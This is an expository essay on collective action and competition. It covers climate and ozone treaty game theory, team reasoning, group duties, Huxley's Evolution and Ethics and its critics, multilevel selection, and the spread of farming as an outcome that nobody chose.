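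A treaty helps, but only partly. Suppose five countries agree to cut for as long as it benefits them. Each gets 5 − 4 = 1. If one leaves, the remaining four would only break even, so suppose they stop cutting. The leaver's payoff then falls from 1 to 0, which gives it a reason to stay. A sixth country won't join, because it gets 5 as an outsider and would get 2 as a member. The ten countries together gain 30, half of what they would gain if all ten cut.

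A threat to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves would not hold all ten countries together. After one departure, the other nine would still gain 5 each by cutting, and they would lose that gain if they carried out the threat. The leaver can therefore expect them to carry on, and it gets 9 instead of 6. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found that a treaty of this kind can keep a large membership only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve separately. Where cooperation matters most, either few countries will sign or many will sign a weak treaty.

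Trade restrictions change the payoffs in this game. Suppose a country that refuses to cut while the other nine do loses 4 in trade. Suppose also that each country that cuts imposes an equal share of this loss, and loses nothing itself by restricting trade.

| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from refusing, no penalty | Payoff from refusing, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
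| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

If all the others cut, a state now does better by cutting too, because cutting brings 6 and refusing brings 5. Cutting is better whenever at least seven others cut, and refusing is better otherwise. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: everyone cuts or nobody does. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so an early signatory ran little risk of cutting alone.

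The penalty also has to be credible. Barrett argues that the penalty for CFCs was credible because free trade would have let factories move to countries outside the treaty and undo the members' cuts. It was also practical, since customs officers only had to watch for a short list of chemicals and the machines that contained them. Making and moving almost anything emits carbon dioxide, so members of a climate treaty would have to measure the emissions behind each import or restrict trade in general, which would hurt them too. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a general restriction, a uniform tariff on all goods from countries outside the club. In his model, even a modest tariff attracts many members if the required cuts are moderate. Without a tariff, no stable club cuts emissions much more than its members would separately. The model assumes that countries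 outside the club don't retaliate, but a large exporter probably would.

Fear of a catastrophe might lead states to cooperate even without a penalty. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people play for money. If a group contributed too little, all its members suffered a large loss. When the players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, most groups succeeded, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they knew only that the required amount lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed, since each player could hope that her own contribution would make no difference. Governments are in a position like the second one, because nobody knows exactly at what temperature an ice sheet becomes unstable.

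### What the United States stood to gain

For at least one country, the ozone problem wasn't like the ten-country game at all. Barrett reports estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in 1988, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties carry out the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

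In the game, a player who cuts alone loses 3, but the United States could expect to get back about 65 times its costs even if no other country acted. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them decades away, so its size depends on the discount rate and on the value that officials put on a life. But even if they overstated the benefit tenfold, it would still have exceeded the cost of acting alone.

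Cutting greenhouse gases looked much less worthwhile for the United States. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares these figures with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have cost the country about 325 billion dollars and brought it benefits of about 12 billion. Both numbers are out of date, because clean energy has become much cheaper and many economists now expect more damage from warming. The result also depends on whose damage counts. Officials in Trump's first term put a much lower price on carbon dioxide than Biden's did, partly because they counted only harm within the United States, while Biden's counted harm worldwide. A government can therefore change its estimate of what a cut is worth by changing the unit of analysis, even if it agrees with its predecessor about the science.

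Self-interest explains only part of the ozone treaty. The United States had good reason to want a treaty as well as a domestic ban, because the other parties' cuts were worth another 2,202 billion dollars to it. Poorer countries had more urgent uses for their money, and many of their citizens had darker skin and a lower risk of skin cancer. The trade limits and the Fund mattered more to these countries.

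### Did humanity act?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can reasonably be considered a group agent. They have scientific panels that report on the ozone layer, a goal written into a treaty, and the means to pursue it. They also change their approach when something gets in the way of that goal. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the parties took up the matter, China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. When the parties learned that the substitutes for CFCs were warming the planet, they added those to the treaty's list of controlled substances.

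Still, an observer can often predict the parties' behaviour better from their separate interests than from their common goal. Going by the goal, she would expect them to pay what their own experts said was necessary, but they agreed on little more than half of the lowest estimate. The aims of individual donors presumably explain that better. The parties seem to act as one mostly when their interests already align, or when the treaty's rules have aligned them.

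The parties include every state, but they can decide only about certain chemicals, whereas Britain's government can take up almost any question that matters to the country. This weakens the argument that humanity acts through the parties much as Britain acts through its government. Most people knew nothing of the negotiations and contributed by buying a refrigerator with a different gas in it. "Humanity saved the ozone layer" is acceptable shorthand for what states did through an institution they had built for the purpose. It becomes misleading when someone adds that humanity is now failing to save the climate, because this implies that the agent that succeeded has grown careless. There is no such agent to blame, because no institution with comparable powers exists for the climate.

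The ozone case shows that states can redirect a trend without a world government. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi counts strong multilateral coordination among the conditions that would let them do so more generally.

### "What should we do?" and "What should I do?"

So far each country has asked what it should do, given what it expects of the others. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold have argued that people sometimes ask instead what "we" should do, find the best combination of actions for the group, and then each do their part. This is called team reasoning. Bacharach's fullest account is *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited after his death.

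The standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two people separately choose High or Low. If both choose High, each gets 10 pounds. If both choose Low, each gets 1 pound, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Almost everyone chooses High, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why using the ordinary theory of rational choice. Under that theory, each of us should choose whatever the other will choose. So "What should I do?" has no answer until I know what you'll do, and you have the same problem. If we ask "What should we do?" instead, the answer is obviously that both of us should choose High.

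The two questions also lead to different choices in the ten-country game without penalties. A self-interested country that asks "What should I do?" will refuse to cut. If it asks "What should we do?", it will cut, because each cut costs 4 and produces 10 for the ten countries together. This holds even if nobody else cuts. A lone cut still gives the other nine countries 9 between them, whereas four villagers who turn up to build a dam that needs a hundred waste their effort. But the lone cutter loses 3, and its citizens may reasonably ask why they should bear that loss for everyone else's benefit.

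Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when she doubts the others. Bacharach holds that people reason as a team when they come to see the situation as a problem for "us", which depends on psychology more than on argument. A team reasoner who realises that others don't see it this way works out the best plan for the group, allowing for the chance that some members won't follow it. Sugden, in *The Logic of Team Reasoning* (2003), makes team reasoning depend on assurance, meaning that a member has reason to do her part only if she has grounds for confidence that the others will do theirs.

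From a member's own point of view, acting on "What should we do?" is safe under two conditions: she would gain nothing by abandoning the plan while the others follow it, and she has enough reason to think they will follow it. In Hi-Lo the first condition holds and the second is easy to meet, since High is the better choice as long as the other player has more than a one in eleven chance of choosing it. In the ten-country game with trade penalties, cutting is the better choice only if each of the other countries is more than 75 per cent likely to cut. Without penalties the first condition fails, so no amount of confidence in the others makes cutting safe. Barrett's advice to treaty designers amounts to turning games that fail the first condition into something more like Hi-Lo.

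Team reasoning also leaves open who "we" are. An oil minister who asks what is best for oil exporters will reach a different answer from one who asks what is best for humanity, though both are reasoning as members of a team. Appeals to think as members of humanity compete with national loyalties, which governments, schools and armies support.

### Can humanity have duties?

If two people both choose Low in Hi-Lo, each has made the best reply to the other, yet something has gone wrong. Those who believe that unorganised groups can have duties think similarly about the climate. Each person's own emissions make very little difference, but on this view we are surely doing something wrong together.

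The main objection is that only agents can have duties. A duty is supposed to guide whoever has it, and a collection of people with no way of making decisions together can't deliberate about a duty or decide to fulfil it. If humanity is not an agent, then on this view "humanity must cut its emissions" assigns a duty to nobody. Lawford-Smith made the same complaint about "we".

In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe replies to the objection that a group can have an obligation without being the audience that has to understand it and respond. If people everywhere have a right to enough food, he thinks, humanity as a whole has the matching obligation, but it is addressed to individuals, who can act on it. In his view, humanity's obligation explains why their separate duties fit together as parts of one task. A sceptic can answer that the importance of feeding people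 already explains this, without an extra duty held by everyone collectively.

Elizabeth Cripps takes a middle position in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). She argues that people can share responsibility for a serious harm that they could have foreseen and avoided, even if they had no common organisation when they caused it. She calls their duty to organise and put things right "weakly collective". One person might respond to this duty by doing what a fair scheme would ask of her, such as flying less, by helping the victims directly, or by pressing for collective action. Cripps gives priority to the last, because someone who reduces her own emissions to zero barely changes the outcome, while a campaigner may help to change the rules for everyone. But most campaigners also change very little alone, so her advice has a smaller version of the same problem.

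In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins accepts the objection but tries to keep what was attractive about the other view. She argues that only groups with their own procedure for making decisions can have duties as groups. When people without such a procedure could do something important together, each has a duty to respond to the others in a way that will get it done. None of the strangers at the bus stop has a duty to lift the car off the trapped person, because none of them can lift it alone. Each has a duty to call to the others, show that she is willing to help, and take hold when they do. If they all stand still, Collins can say what each of them did wrong without treating the group as an agent.

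Her account fits the climate best. Like Cripps's, it directs people and governments to build institutions, and it doesn't need the claim that humanity can already act. Wringe's view has one advantage in that it can describe a shared failure even when each person has done all she could to enlist the others. It is less clear that anyone needs to be at fault in that case.

International law mostly assigns duties to states. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that states must take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate and must cooperate. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate companies, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. A state remains responsible even when many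 others contribute to the damage, because scientists can estimate each one's share of emissions. States owe these duties to the international community as a whole, and in that sense to humanity, so even a state that has suffered no special injury may object when another breaks them.

The Court also held that the duties to prevent harm and to cooperate are part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. Leaving the Paris Agreement therefore does not release the United States from these duties. But the opinion is advisory, and a government that disregards it faces no loss of trade comparable to the one that made it expensive to stay out of the Montreal Protocol.

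## Huxley's garden: whether a society can resist the cosmic process

A country that gives up an advantage to protect the climate is resisting pressure from competitors that don't. The English biologist T. H. Huxley asked whether a society can resist competition in general, and the natural selection it drives. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in May 1893, he argued that society should fight the process Charles Darwin had described. This surprised many people, because Huxley was Darwin's best-known defender, and critics accused him of contradicting himself. He answered them in 1894 with the Prolegomena, a long introduction to *Evolution and Ethics* that compares society to a garden.

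Huxley called the process that produced everything in nature, including people, the cosmic process. Among living things it depends on three tendencies: offspring vary, the conditions of life favour some variations over others, and every species multiplies faster than its food supply. This causes a struggle for existence, and the survivors are the "fittest" only in the sense that they suit the conditions of the time. Huxley pointed out that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

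Moral conduct is nearly the opposite. People restrain themselves and help their neighbours, and the aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but so had immoral ones, and a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it. He thought nature was indifferent to morality. According to Goslee's *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation* (2004), the biologist George Williams later complained that Huxley should have called nature immoral.

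### The gardener

Huxley's garden was at his new house in Eastbourne. Three or four years earlier, a wall had cut off a patch of the Sussex downs, and people had rooted out the native plants and brought in others from all over the world. Outside the wall, hundreds of seedlings compete for space and food enough for one, and frost and drought kill the weak. Inside, the gardener limits the number of plants, gives each enough room and protects it from the weather. Huxley says that the cosmic process adjusts plants to their conditions, while gardening adjusts the conditions to the plants.

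Plants can still change after the struggle for existence has stopped. The gardener keeps the varieties he likes and destroys the rest, which is how wild kale became cabbage. Selection continues inside the wall, but he has redirected it towards what he finds useful or beautiful.

But the gardener has to keep working. If he left, the wall would decay, weeds would choke the exotic plants, and after a century or two little would remain except foundations. He would also have to give up his gooseberries if the climate of the Cretaceous returned. Otherwise Huxley sees no reason why the garden should not last indefinitely. Huxley can be so confident because the gardener is a single agent who does not compete with the plants for space.

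### The colony and its administrator

Huxley next imagines a shipload of English colonists landing in Tasmania in the mid-eighteenth century. They clear the native vegetation, kill or drive out the animals, and bring in English grain, sheep and dogs. He calls the colony "a composite unit" that competes with everything around it. If the settlers work hard and work together, they will win. If they are lazy or fight among themselves, the settlement will vanish within a few decades.

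The colony resists the cosmic process in a narrower sense than the gardener does. Its members stop competing with one another for food and safety, but this makes them stronger competitors against outsiders. Huxley accepts that morality works with the cosmic process insofar as it strengthens a society against nature or other societies.

To show what a complete victory would take, Huxley puts the colony under an administrator who is as superior to people as people are to their cattle. The administrator exterminates the native rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants", and picks settlers who suit his ideal. He guarantees everyone a living and provides houses, drains and roads. But the better he does his job, the faster the settlers multiply, because hunger, disease and violence no longer keep their numbers down. When the colony can expand no further, the struggle for food returns and destroys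 the peace. An administrator guided only by science would then get rid of the incurably ill, the infirm old, the deformed and excess infants, as a gardener gets rid of surplus plants.

Goslee points out that Huxley disapproved of birth control and does not consider it here, so his administrator has to start culling. Huxley's argument shows that population growth can undo a society's internal peace, but not that prosperity must lead to such growth.

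Huxley argues that no real society has an administrator like this, because its rulers have to come from among its own members. He says that people who hope to improve humanity by selective breeding expect the pigeons to be their own Sir John Sebright, a famous breeder. He accepts that a despot could be ruthless enough to do this, and that a mob could be worse, but he thinks nobody is intelligent enough. Even the keenest judge of character could not pick out the future good citizens from a hundred boys and girls under fourteen. Many qualities only show in adult life, when people may already have had children. Their effects also depend on circumstances, since the courage that wins one man promotion as a soldier may lead another to the gallows.

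A real society can therefore do only half of the gardener's job, because it can improve the conditions in which people live but cannot select the people. Huxley thought better conditions alone had been enough to transform England. He saw no evidence that the English had changed in body or mind since Shakespeare's time, although their civilisation had changed enormously.

### The beehive and the conscience

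A beehive seems to achieve what the administrator wants, though it has no administrator. Every bee has its share of food and its own work, and Huxley remarks that bees have duties but no rights. He jokes that a philosophical drone would credit the workers' devotion to an eternal, innate moral principle. A biologist would see an automatic mechanism that the struggle for existence had shaped over long ages.

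Bees are born for their tasks, but nobody is born fit only to be a farm labourer. People also inherit a strong wish to do as they please, because their more assertive ancestors tended to win. Huxley thinks three things hold this wish in check: affection between parents and children, a readiness to imitate other people and catch their feelings, and above all fear of what the neighbours think. Conscience grows out of these. This gives him another objection to the administrator's methods. People who habitually weeded out the weak would have to suppress their own sympathy, and without it little except calculation would stop them from harming one another.

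### The person who restrains himself

One person who gives up the struggle alone does much worse than the gardener or the colony. Huxley's example is the golden rule, which, if followed strictly, would stop anyone from enforcing the law, because anyone in a thief's place would most want to stay out of prison. He asks what would become of the garden if the gardener treated slugs and trespassers as he would like to be treated in their place. People can live by the rule, even partly, only under the protection of a society that rejects it. Without that protection, they may hope for heaven, but "other people will be masters of the earth".

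In the lecture, Huxley discusses Buddhists and Stoics, who tried to free themselves from the desires that drive the struggle. He admires them but calls their renunciation a flight from the battlefield. That complaint is fair if the aim is to change the world, but a monk who wants to stop grasping, and does, has succeeded by his own standard. As Huxley notes, Buddhism also spread over much of Asia without the help of state power, so withdrawal from the struggle became a trend.

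Huxley advises a society to look for a middle way. In the 1894 preface, which Goslee quotes, he wrote that a society will be destroyed from without if it renounces self-assertion and from within if self-assertion dominates. He says in the Prolegomena that even if the whole human race belonged to "one vast polity" with perfect justice, and so had no rival societies to threaten it, it would still have to struggle against nature, and overpopulation could still revive the struggle inside it. He was more hopeful in the lecture, where he saw no limit to how far intelligence and will, "organized in common effort", might change the conditions of life. With that phrase, he assumes the cooperation that his colonists have to achieve.

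### Whose colony?

Huxley compares colonists in Tasmania to a gardener, but a gardener defeats only weeds, while the colonists also defeat the people who already live there. His example is set a few decades before the British settled the island in 1803. Within about thirty years of settlement, violence and disease had killed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal people, and officials had moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island. Descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania.

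Huxley does not recommend this outcome, but his comparison makes it look like a victory of human art over nature. That conflicts with his own definition of art in the Prolegomena, which includes everything people make, "from a flint implement to a cathedral". By that definition, the Aboriginal Tasmanians practised art too, since they made stone tools and burned the land to manage it. The example is a contest between two societies, described from the standpoint of one.

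The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* quotes an earlier essay in which Huxley said that society differs from nature in "having a definite moral object". It matters whose object this is. A colony with a governor, a treasury and soldiers can pursue a goal such as securing farmland, and may well qualify as a group agent, but its goals come from the people who have a say in running it. In Tasmania those people did not include the Aboriginal inhabitants, or the many convicts Britain shipped there against their will. If we take everyone on the island as the unit, it is hard to name any shared goal the settlement advanced.

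Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), defended such displacement. He asked whether a country was better with a million Native Americans or with twenty million "civilised whites". He condemned the conquerors' methods, but held that the better organised race would have spread even if it had treated the natives with perfect fairness, and added that all the natives of a century earlier would be dead by then in any case. That last argument would excuse any massacre that happened long enough ago, and it ignores the descendants the victims might have had. His comparison of totals treats the land's population as one quantity to be increased, so one people's losses don't matter if another's gains are larger.

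### Is there a conflict at all?

Stephen's main objection was that morality continues the cosmic process. Even wolves depend on the sheep they eat, he argued, and a bird that sits on her eggs risks her life for the next generation. People gradually extended this kind of alliance from the family to the clan and then to the modern state, where millions live together without killing one another. Because the planet has room for only so many people, Stephen thought morality could make the struggle more humane but never end it.

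Others attacked Huxley's logic. The philosopher Herbert Spencer asked what ethical man is a product of, if not the cosmic process. In a note to the lecture, Huxley had conceded that morality is part of the larger process, just as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. An anonymous reviewer, whom Goslee quotes, replied that a governor makes an engine work better rather than opposing it. In the Prolegomena, Huxley used the better comparison of a man trying to break a string by pulling on both ends. His right arm works against his left, although both draw on the same strength.

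Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), agreed with the critics that a revolt against the cosmos could draw on nothing outside it, but he thought Huxley was right about the more important question. If survival is the only standard, then whatever survives is good, and what we now call good will become evil as soon as conditions stop favouring it. Seth concluded that the moral life must be the purpose of the universe. That is a much bigger claim, and our valuing something above everything else does not establish it.

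The American philosopher John Dewey replied to Huxley in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898). Dewey accepted that a garden needs constant work but denied that the gardener opposes nature. The gardener's plants are foreign to that plot, but they grow naturally somewhere, and he raises them with ordinary sunlight and water, so he is using one part of nature to control another. Dewey therefore called man "an organ of the cosmic process in effecting its own progress".

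Dewey treats "fitness" similarly. People now have to fit conditions that include laws, habits and ideals, so the unfit are roughly the antisocial. He imagines an early leader urging his group not to kill its sick and old. The leader says that caring for them uses up food, but that it will teach the group foresight and bind its members together, so that no rival will be able to withstand them. For Dewey, the real tension is between habits that suited earlier conditions and what people need to do now.

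Dewey solves the puzzle of how something within nature could rebel against it. People can oppose one part of nature while belonging to the whole, just as a dam can hold back a river although both obey the same physics. But if the gardener stops work, weeds will take over the plot, whether we call this nature defeating art or one part of nature displacing another. To that extent, Huxley could have accepted Dewey's new description of the conflict without changing his advice.

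Dewey's account of fitness makes more difference, and Huxley's position is stronger here. In a society built on slavery, a prosperous slave-owner seems to fit the conditions and an abolitionist does not. Dewey would say that fitness includes being ready for change, but that vindicates the abolitionist only if change comes, and she was right even if it never did. The leader's speech has the same weakness, since a group that cared for its sick might have lost the war because of it, and Huxley can still say that the better side lost. Dewey's "man" is also a very large unit. Unlike the organs of one body, people serve groups with different interests, and one group may solve its problems by passing them on to another.

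Other writers have advised following the cosmic trend. According to the guide *Jungle versus Garden*, Spencer argued that governments should not interfere with competition between people, just as no government interferes with competition between other living things. Seth, however, quotes him as denying that the fittest are the best and accepting a duty to soften the struggle. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, want technology and markets, and above all artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible. Its founders spoke of following the "will of the universe", meaning a supposed physical tendency towards civilisations that capture more and more energy. Huxley's example of the lichens answers both views, since nobody has a reason to want an outcome just because a process reliably leads to it.

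### How groups suppress competition without a gardener

Biologists now have a theory of how a composite unit can arise with nobody in charge. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of changes after which things that had reproduced separately could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells into animals and plants, and some solitary insects into colonies. At each step, competition among the parts could have wrecked the whole. A human cell that divides as fast as it can will outgrow its neighbours and cause cancer. Most animals reduce the danger by starting life as a single fertilised egg. Their cells then share nearly all their genes, so a cell gains almost nothing, in evolutionary terms, by outbreeding the others.

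Hives are less harmonious than Huxley believed. Worker honeybees can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that other workers destroy most of these eggs, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Because the queen mates with many males, a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Selection has therefore favoured workers that destroy one another's eggs.

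Huxley thought that human restraint had spread because the most orderly and loyal tribes outlasted the rest. A simple model shows the strength and the limit of this idea. Suppose there are two tribes of 100 people, and each child has one parent and takes after them. The orderly tribe has 80 restrained people and 20 grasping ones, while the disorderly tribe has 20 restrained and 80 grasping. Everyone does better among restrained people, so a restrained person has an average of 1.8 children in the orderly tribe and 1.2 in the disorderly one. In each tribe, a grasping person has on average 0.2 more children than a restrained one.

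| | Restrained people now | Restrained people in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly tribe | 80 of 100 (80%) | 144 of 184 (78%) |
| Disorderly tribe | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Both tribes together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 168 of 320 (52.5%) |
| The same people merged into one tribe | 100 of 200 (50%) | 150 of 320 (47%) |

Restrained people become a smaller share of each tribe but a larger share of the combined population, because the orderly tribe grows faster. Someone who studied only individuals within a tribe would predict that restraint was dying out, while someone who compared the tribes would predict that it was spreading. The overall gain is temporary, since grasping people are still becoming a larger share of both tribes and will eventually prevail. If the tribes merge, the gain disappears at once, because there is no longer a disorderly tribe to outgrow.

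If the other members police the grasping by taking away their extra 0.2, the grasping have no advantage, and restraint persists even in the merged tribe. So Huxley's "one vast polity" could in principle keep its internal peace. But policing takes effort, and each member would prefer to leave it to others. Among many tribes, those that police themselves well can replace those that don't. A society that includes everyone has no rival to replace it, so its members would have to notice and repair any decay in policing themselves.

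The philosopher Samir Okasha draws a distinction in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) that makes humanity an even less likely candidate for this kind of transition. A group may count as successful because its members have many offspring, or because it founds many new groups, as a hive does when it swarms. Okasha suggests that the second kind of success becomes important only late in a transition, when the group is becoming an individual in its own right. England founded colonies, and Huxley's settlers might have founded more, but humanity as a whole has no daughter civilisations. Selection among civilisations therefore cannot have made humanity into a unit as selection did the hive. If humanity settled space, it might acquire daughter civilisations, along with new competition between their values.

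### Dawkins and the selfish replicators

Richard Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) with a claim much like Huxley's, that people alone on earth "can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself. Dawkins meant both genes and memes, his word for ideas and habits that spread by imitation. Genes are "selfish" only in the sense that those whose effects help them spread become more common. In a later edition he remarked that people already rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception.

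The psychologist Susan Blackmore objected in *The Meme Machine* (1999) that there is no one to rebel, because the self is itself a product of memes. But Dewey's gardener suggests that a person produced by genes and memes can still act against some of their effects, just as the gardener can pull up weeds although he is as much a part of nature as they are.

It is harder to say who "we" are. A couple can depart from the trend completely by having no children, and they need nobody else's permission. But this does not redirect the trend, because selection still favours whatever inherited traits lead other people to have more children. Redirecting it for everyone would take an agreement, and Dawkins was much less confident about agreements. He explained in the same book that a population of peaceful animals may do better than a mixed one and still be open to invasion by a single aggressor. People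 have the foresight to make a pact, but he warned that even their pacts are constantly at risk of collapse, because each member can gain by breaking them.

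## The spread of farming: a change that competition may have forced

Twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Hardly anyone does now. People who wanted to prevent the spread of farming would have needed a pact like the ones Dawkins thought fragile, but they couldn't have proposed one because they had no way of reaching most of the others. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses this change as its main historical example of competition producing an outcome that nobody chose.

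Farming a piece of land feeds more people than foraging on it. Farming communities therefore grew, and they tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or became farmers. But the farmers were often hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced. In 1987 the scientist and writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Diamond's phrase implies that the human race is an agent that compared two ways of life and picked the worse one.

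### What skeletons and DNA reveal

Much of the evidence about health comes from graves. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, George Armelagos and his colleagues compared people buried before and after the local population took up maize farming, around AD 1150. Diamond reports that the farmers had nearly 50 per cent more of the tooth defects that form when a child goes hungry or falls ill, four times as much anaemia, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Armelagos estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

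Height is another clue, since badly fed children grow into shorter adults, but height also depends on genes. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak and colleagues (2022) allowed for this by predicting the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their DNA. On average, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, fell short of their predicted height by 3.8 centimetres more than earlier foragers did. Allowing for differences in ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.8 centimetres, which could easily be due to chance.

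Skeletons can also be misleading evidence of health. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton without lesions, while a tougher child who survives for years may develop them. More lesions can therefore mean that more people survived. A low average age at death is ambiguous too, because a population with many births buries many children even if each child's chances of survival are no worse. This makes the fall from 26 to 19 years at Dickson Mounds weaker evidence than it seems.

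Studies of living people show more directly how a population can grow while its members' lives get harder. Some of the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, have begun to settle and farm. *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers* (Page and colleagues, 2016) found that settled mothers lost more children but bore so many more that they still had more surviving children. Mark Dyble and colleagues reported in 2019 that Agta who mainly farmed worked about thirty hours a week, compared with about twenty for those who mainly foraged.

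DNA helps to show whether farmers themselves spread or only the practice of farming. If foragers had just copied their neighbours, later farmers would have inherited mostly local DNA. Assadi relies on a 1991 study of the genes of living Europeans, but geneticists can now examine DNA from ancient skeletons. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace et al., 2019) compared six foragers with 67 early farmers. The farmers descended mainly from people who had spread across Europe from around the Aegean, and they had little ancestry from Britain's foragers. In central Anatolia, however, the first farmers descended mostly from foragers who already lived there.

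Both findings fit the view that farming spread because farmers multiplied, but only the British one suggests that newcomers displaced the people they met. The Anatolian foragers had no farming neighbours, so competition between farmers and foragers can't explain why they began farming. The DNA doesn't show whether the newcomers in Britain killed the foragers, infected them or just outnumbered them.

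### Choices and reversals

Some scholars think people had far more choice than this account allows. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott notes that people in the Middle East grew crops for some four thousand years before the first lasting states appeared there. Many combined farming with fishing, hunting and gathering, and could rely on one when another failed. Early rulers wanted grain because it ripens at a known time and is easy to measure, store and tax. They used force to keep farmers in the fields, and many farmers ran away. Scott thinks people outside states often lived better than those ruled by them, and that much of the world remained outside state control until about 1600.

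The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). Experiments suggest that people who harvested wild wheat with sickles and resowed it could have domesticated it in as little as twenty or thirty years, and in two hundred at most. Domestication in the Middle East took about three thousand years. Graeber and Wengrow infer that people were growing crops on the side and took care not to depend on them. They also write that around 3300 BC, most people in Britain seem to have given up growing cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their pigs and cattle.

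These cases are evidence against farming having spread steadily after its invention, but much weaker evidence against a long-run trend. People in Britain took up cereals again in the Bronze Age, and the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore estimated in 1968 that foragers made up only about one per cent of the world's population by 1500. Scott's runaways also needed somewhere to go, and leaving became harder as farmers and states took over more of the good land, even for people who wanted to leave as much as their ancestors had.

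### Why one band's refusal doesn't stop the trend

A small difference in growth is enough to produce this result. Suppose farmers and foragers start in equal numbers and the farming population grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster.

| Years | Farmers for each forager | Foragers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 148 | 0.7% |

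Over a 25-year generation, the farming population grows by about 2.5 per cent relative to the foraging population. That is one extra survivor for every forty people, a difference nobody at the time would have noticed.

Suppose there are a hundred equal bands and 99 of them refuse to farm. The single farming band will still outnumber all the others combined after about 4,600 years. Doubling the number of bands that refuse would delay this by only about 700 years. Each band that refuses departs from the trend but hardly slows it. To redirect the trend, the foragers would have had to stop every band from farming, including bands they had never met.

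The calculation assumes that the difference in growth never changes, which is unrealistic over such a long time. It also leaves out how refusing to farm harmed a band. A band that keeps its valley loses nothing by becoming a smaller share of humanity, and may not even know that it has. It is threatened once the farmers' grandchildren want the valley, so whether it can keep its way of life depends mainly on whether it can keep its land.

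### What counts as an evolutionary future

Assadi worries that something similar could happen again, on a larger scale. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result doesn't have to be bad, but it must differ greatly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. Competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary. Nor does a compromise that leaves everybody slightly dissatisfied.

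The spread of farming fits this definition only if most foragers would have rejected it, which we can't know for certain. Assadi says they probably would have, given what it did to their health and way of life. That is plausible if they were comparing a forager's life with an early farmer's. If they could have seen ten thousand years ahead, they might have decided differently, since farming eventually supported cities, science and medicine. But those later benefits don't mean that people chose the change, because the first farmers knew nothing about them.

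### Three conditions that could prevent it

A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage. If one had existed in the Stone Age and preferred foraging, it could have sent people to pull up the wheat. Following Max Weber, Assadi defines a world government as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force over all of humanity. Such a government might arise if national elites gradually merged into one, or if a new ideology united them. An observer in AD 600 wondering who would control both the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

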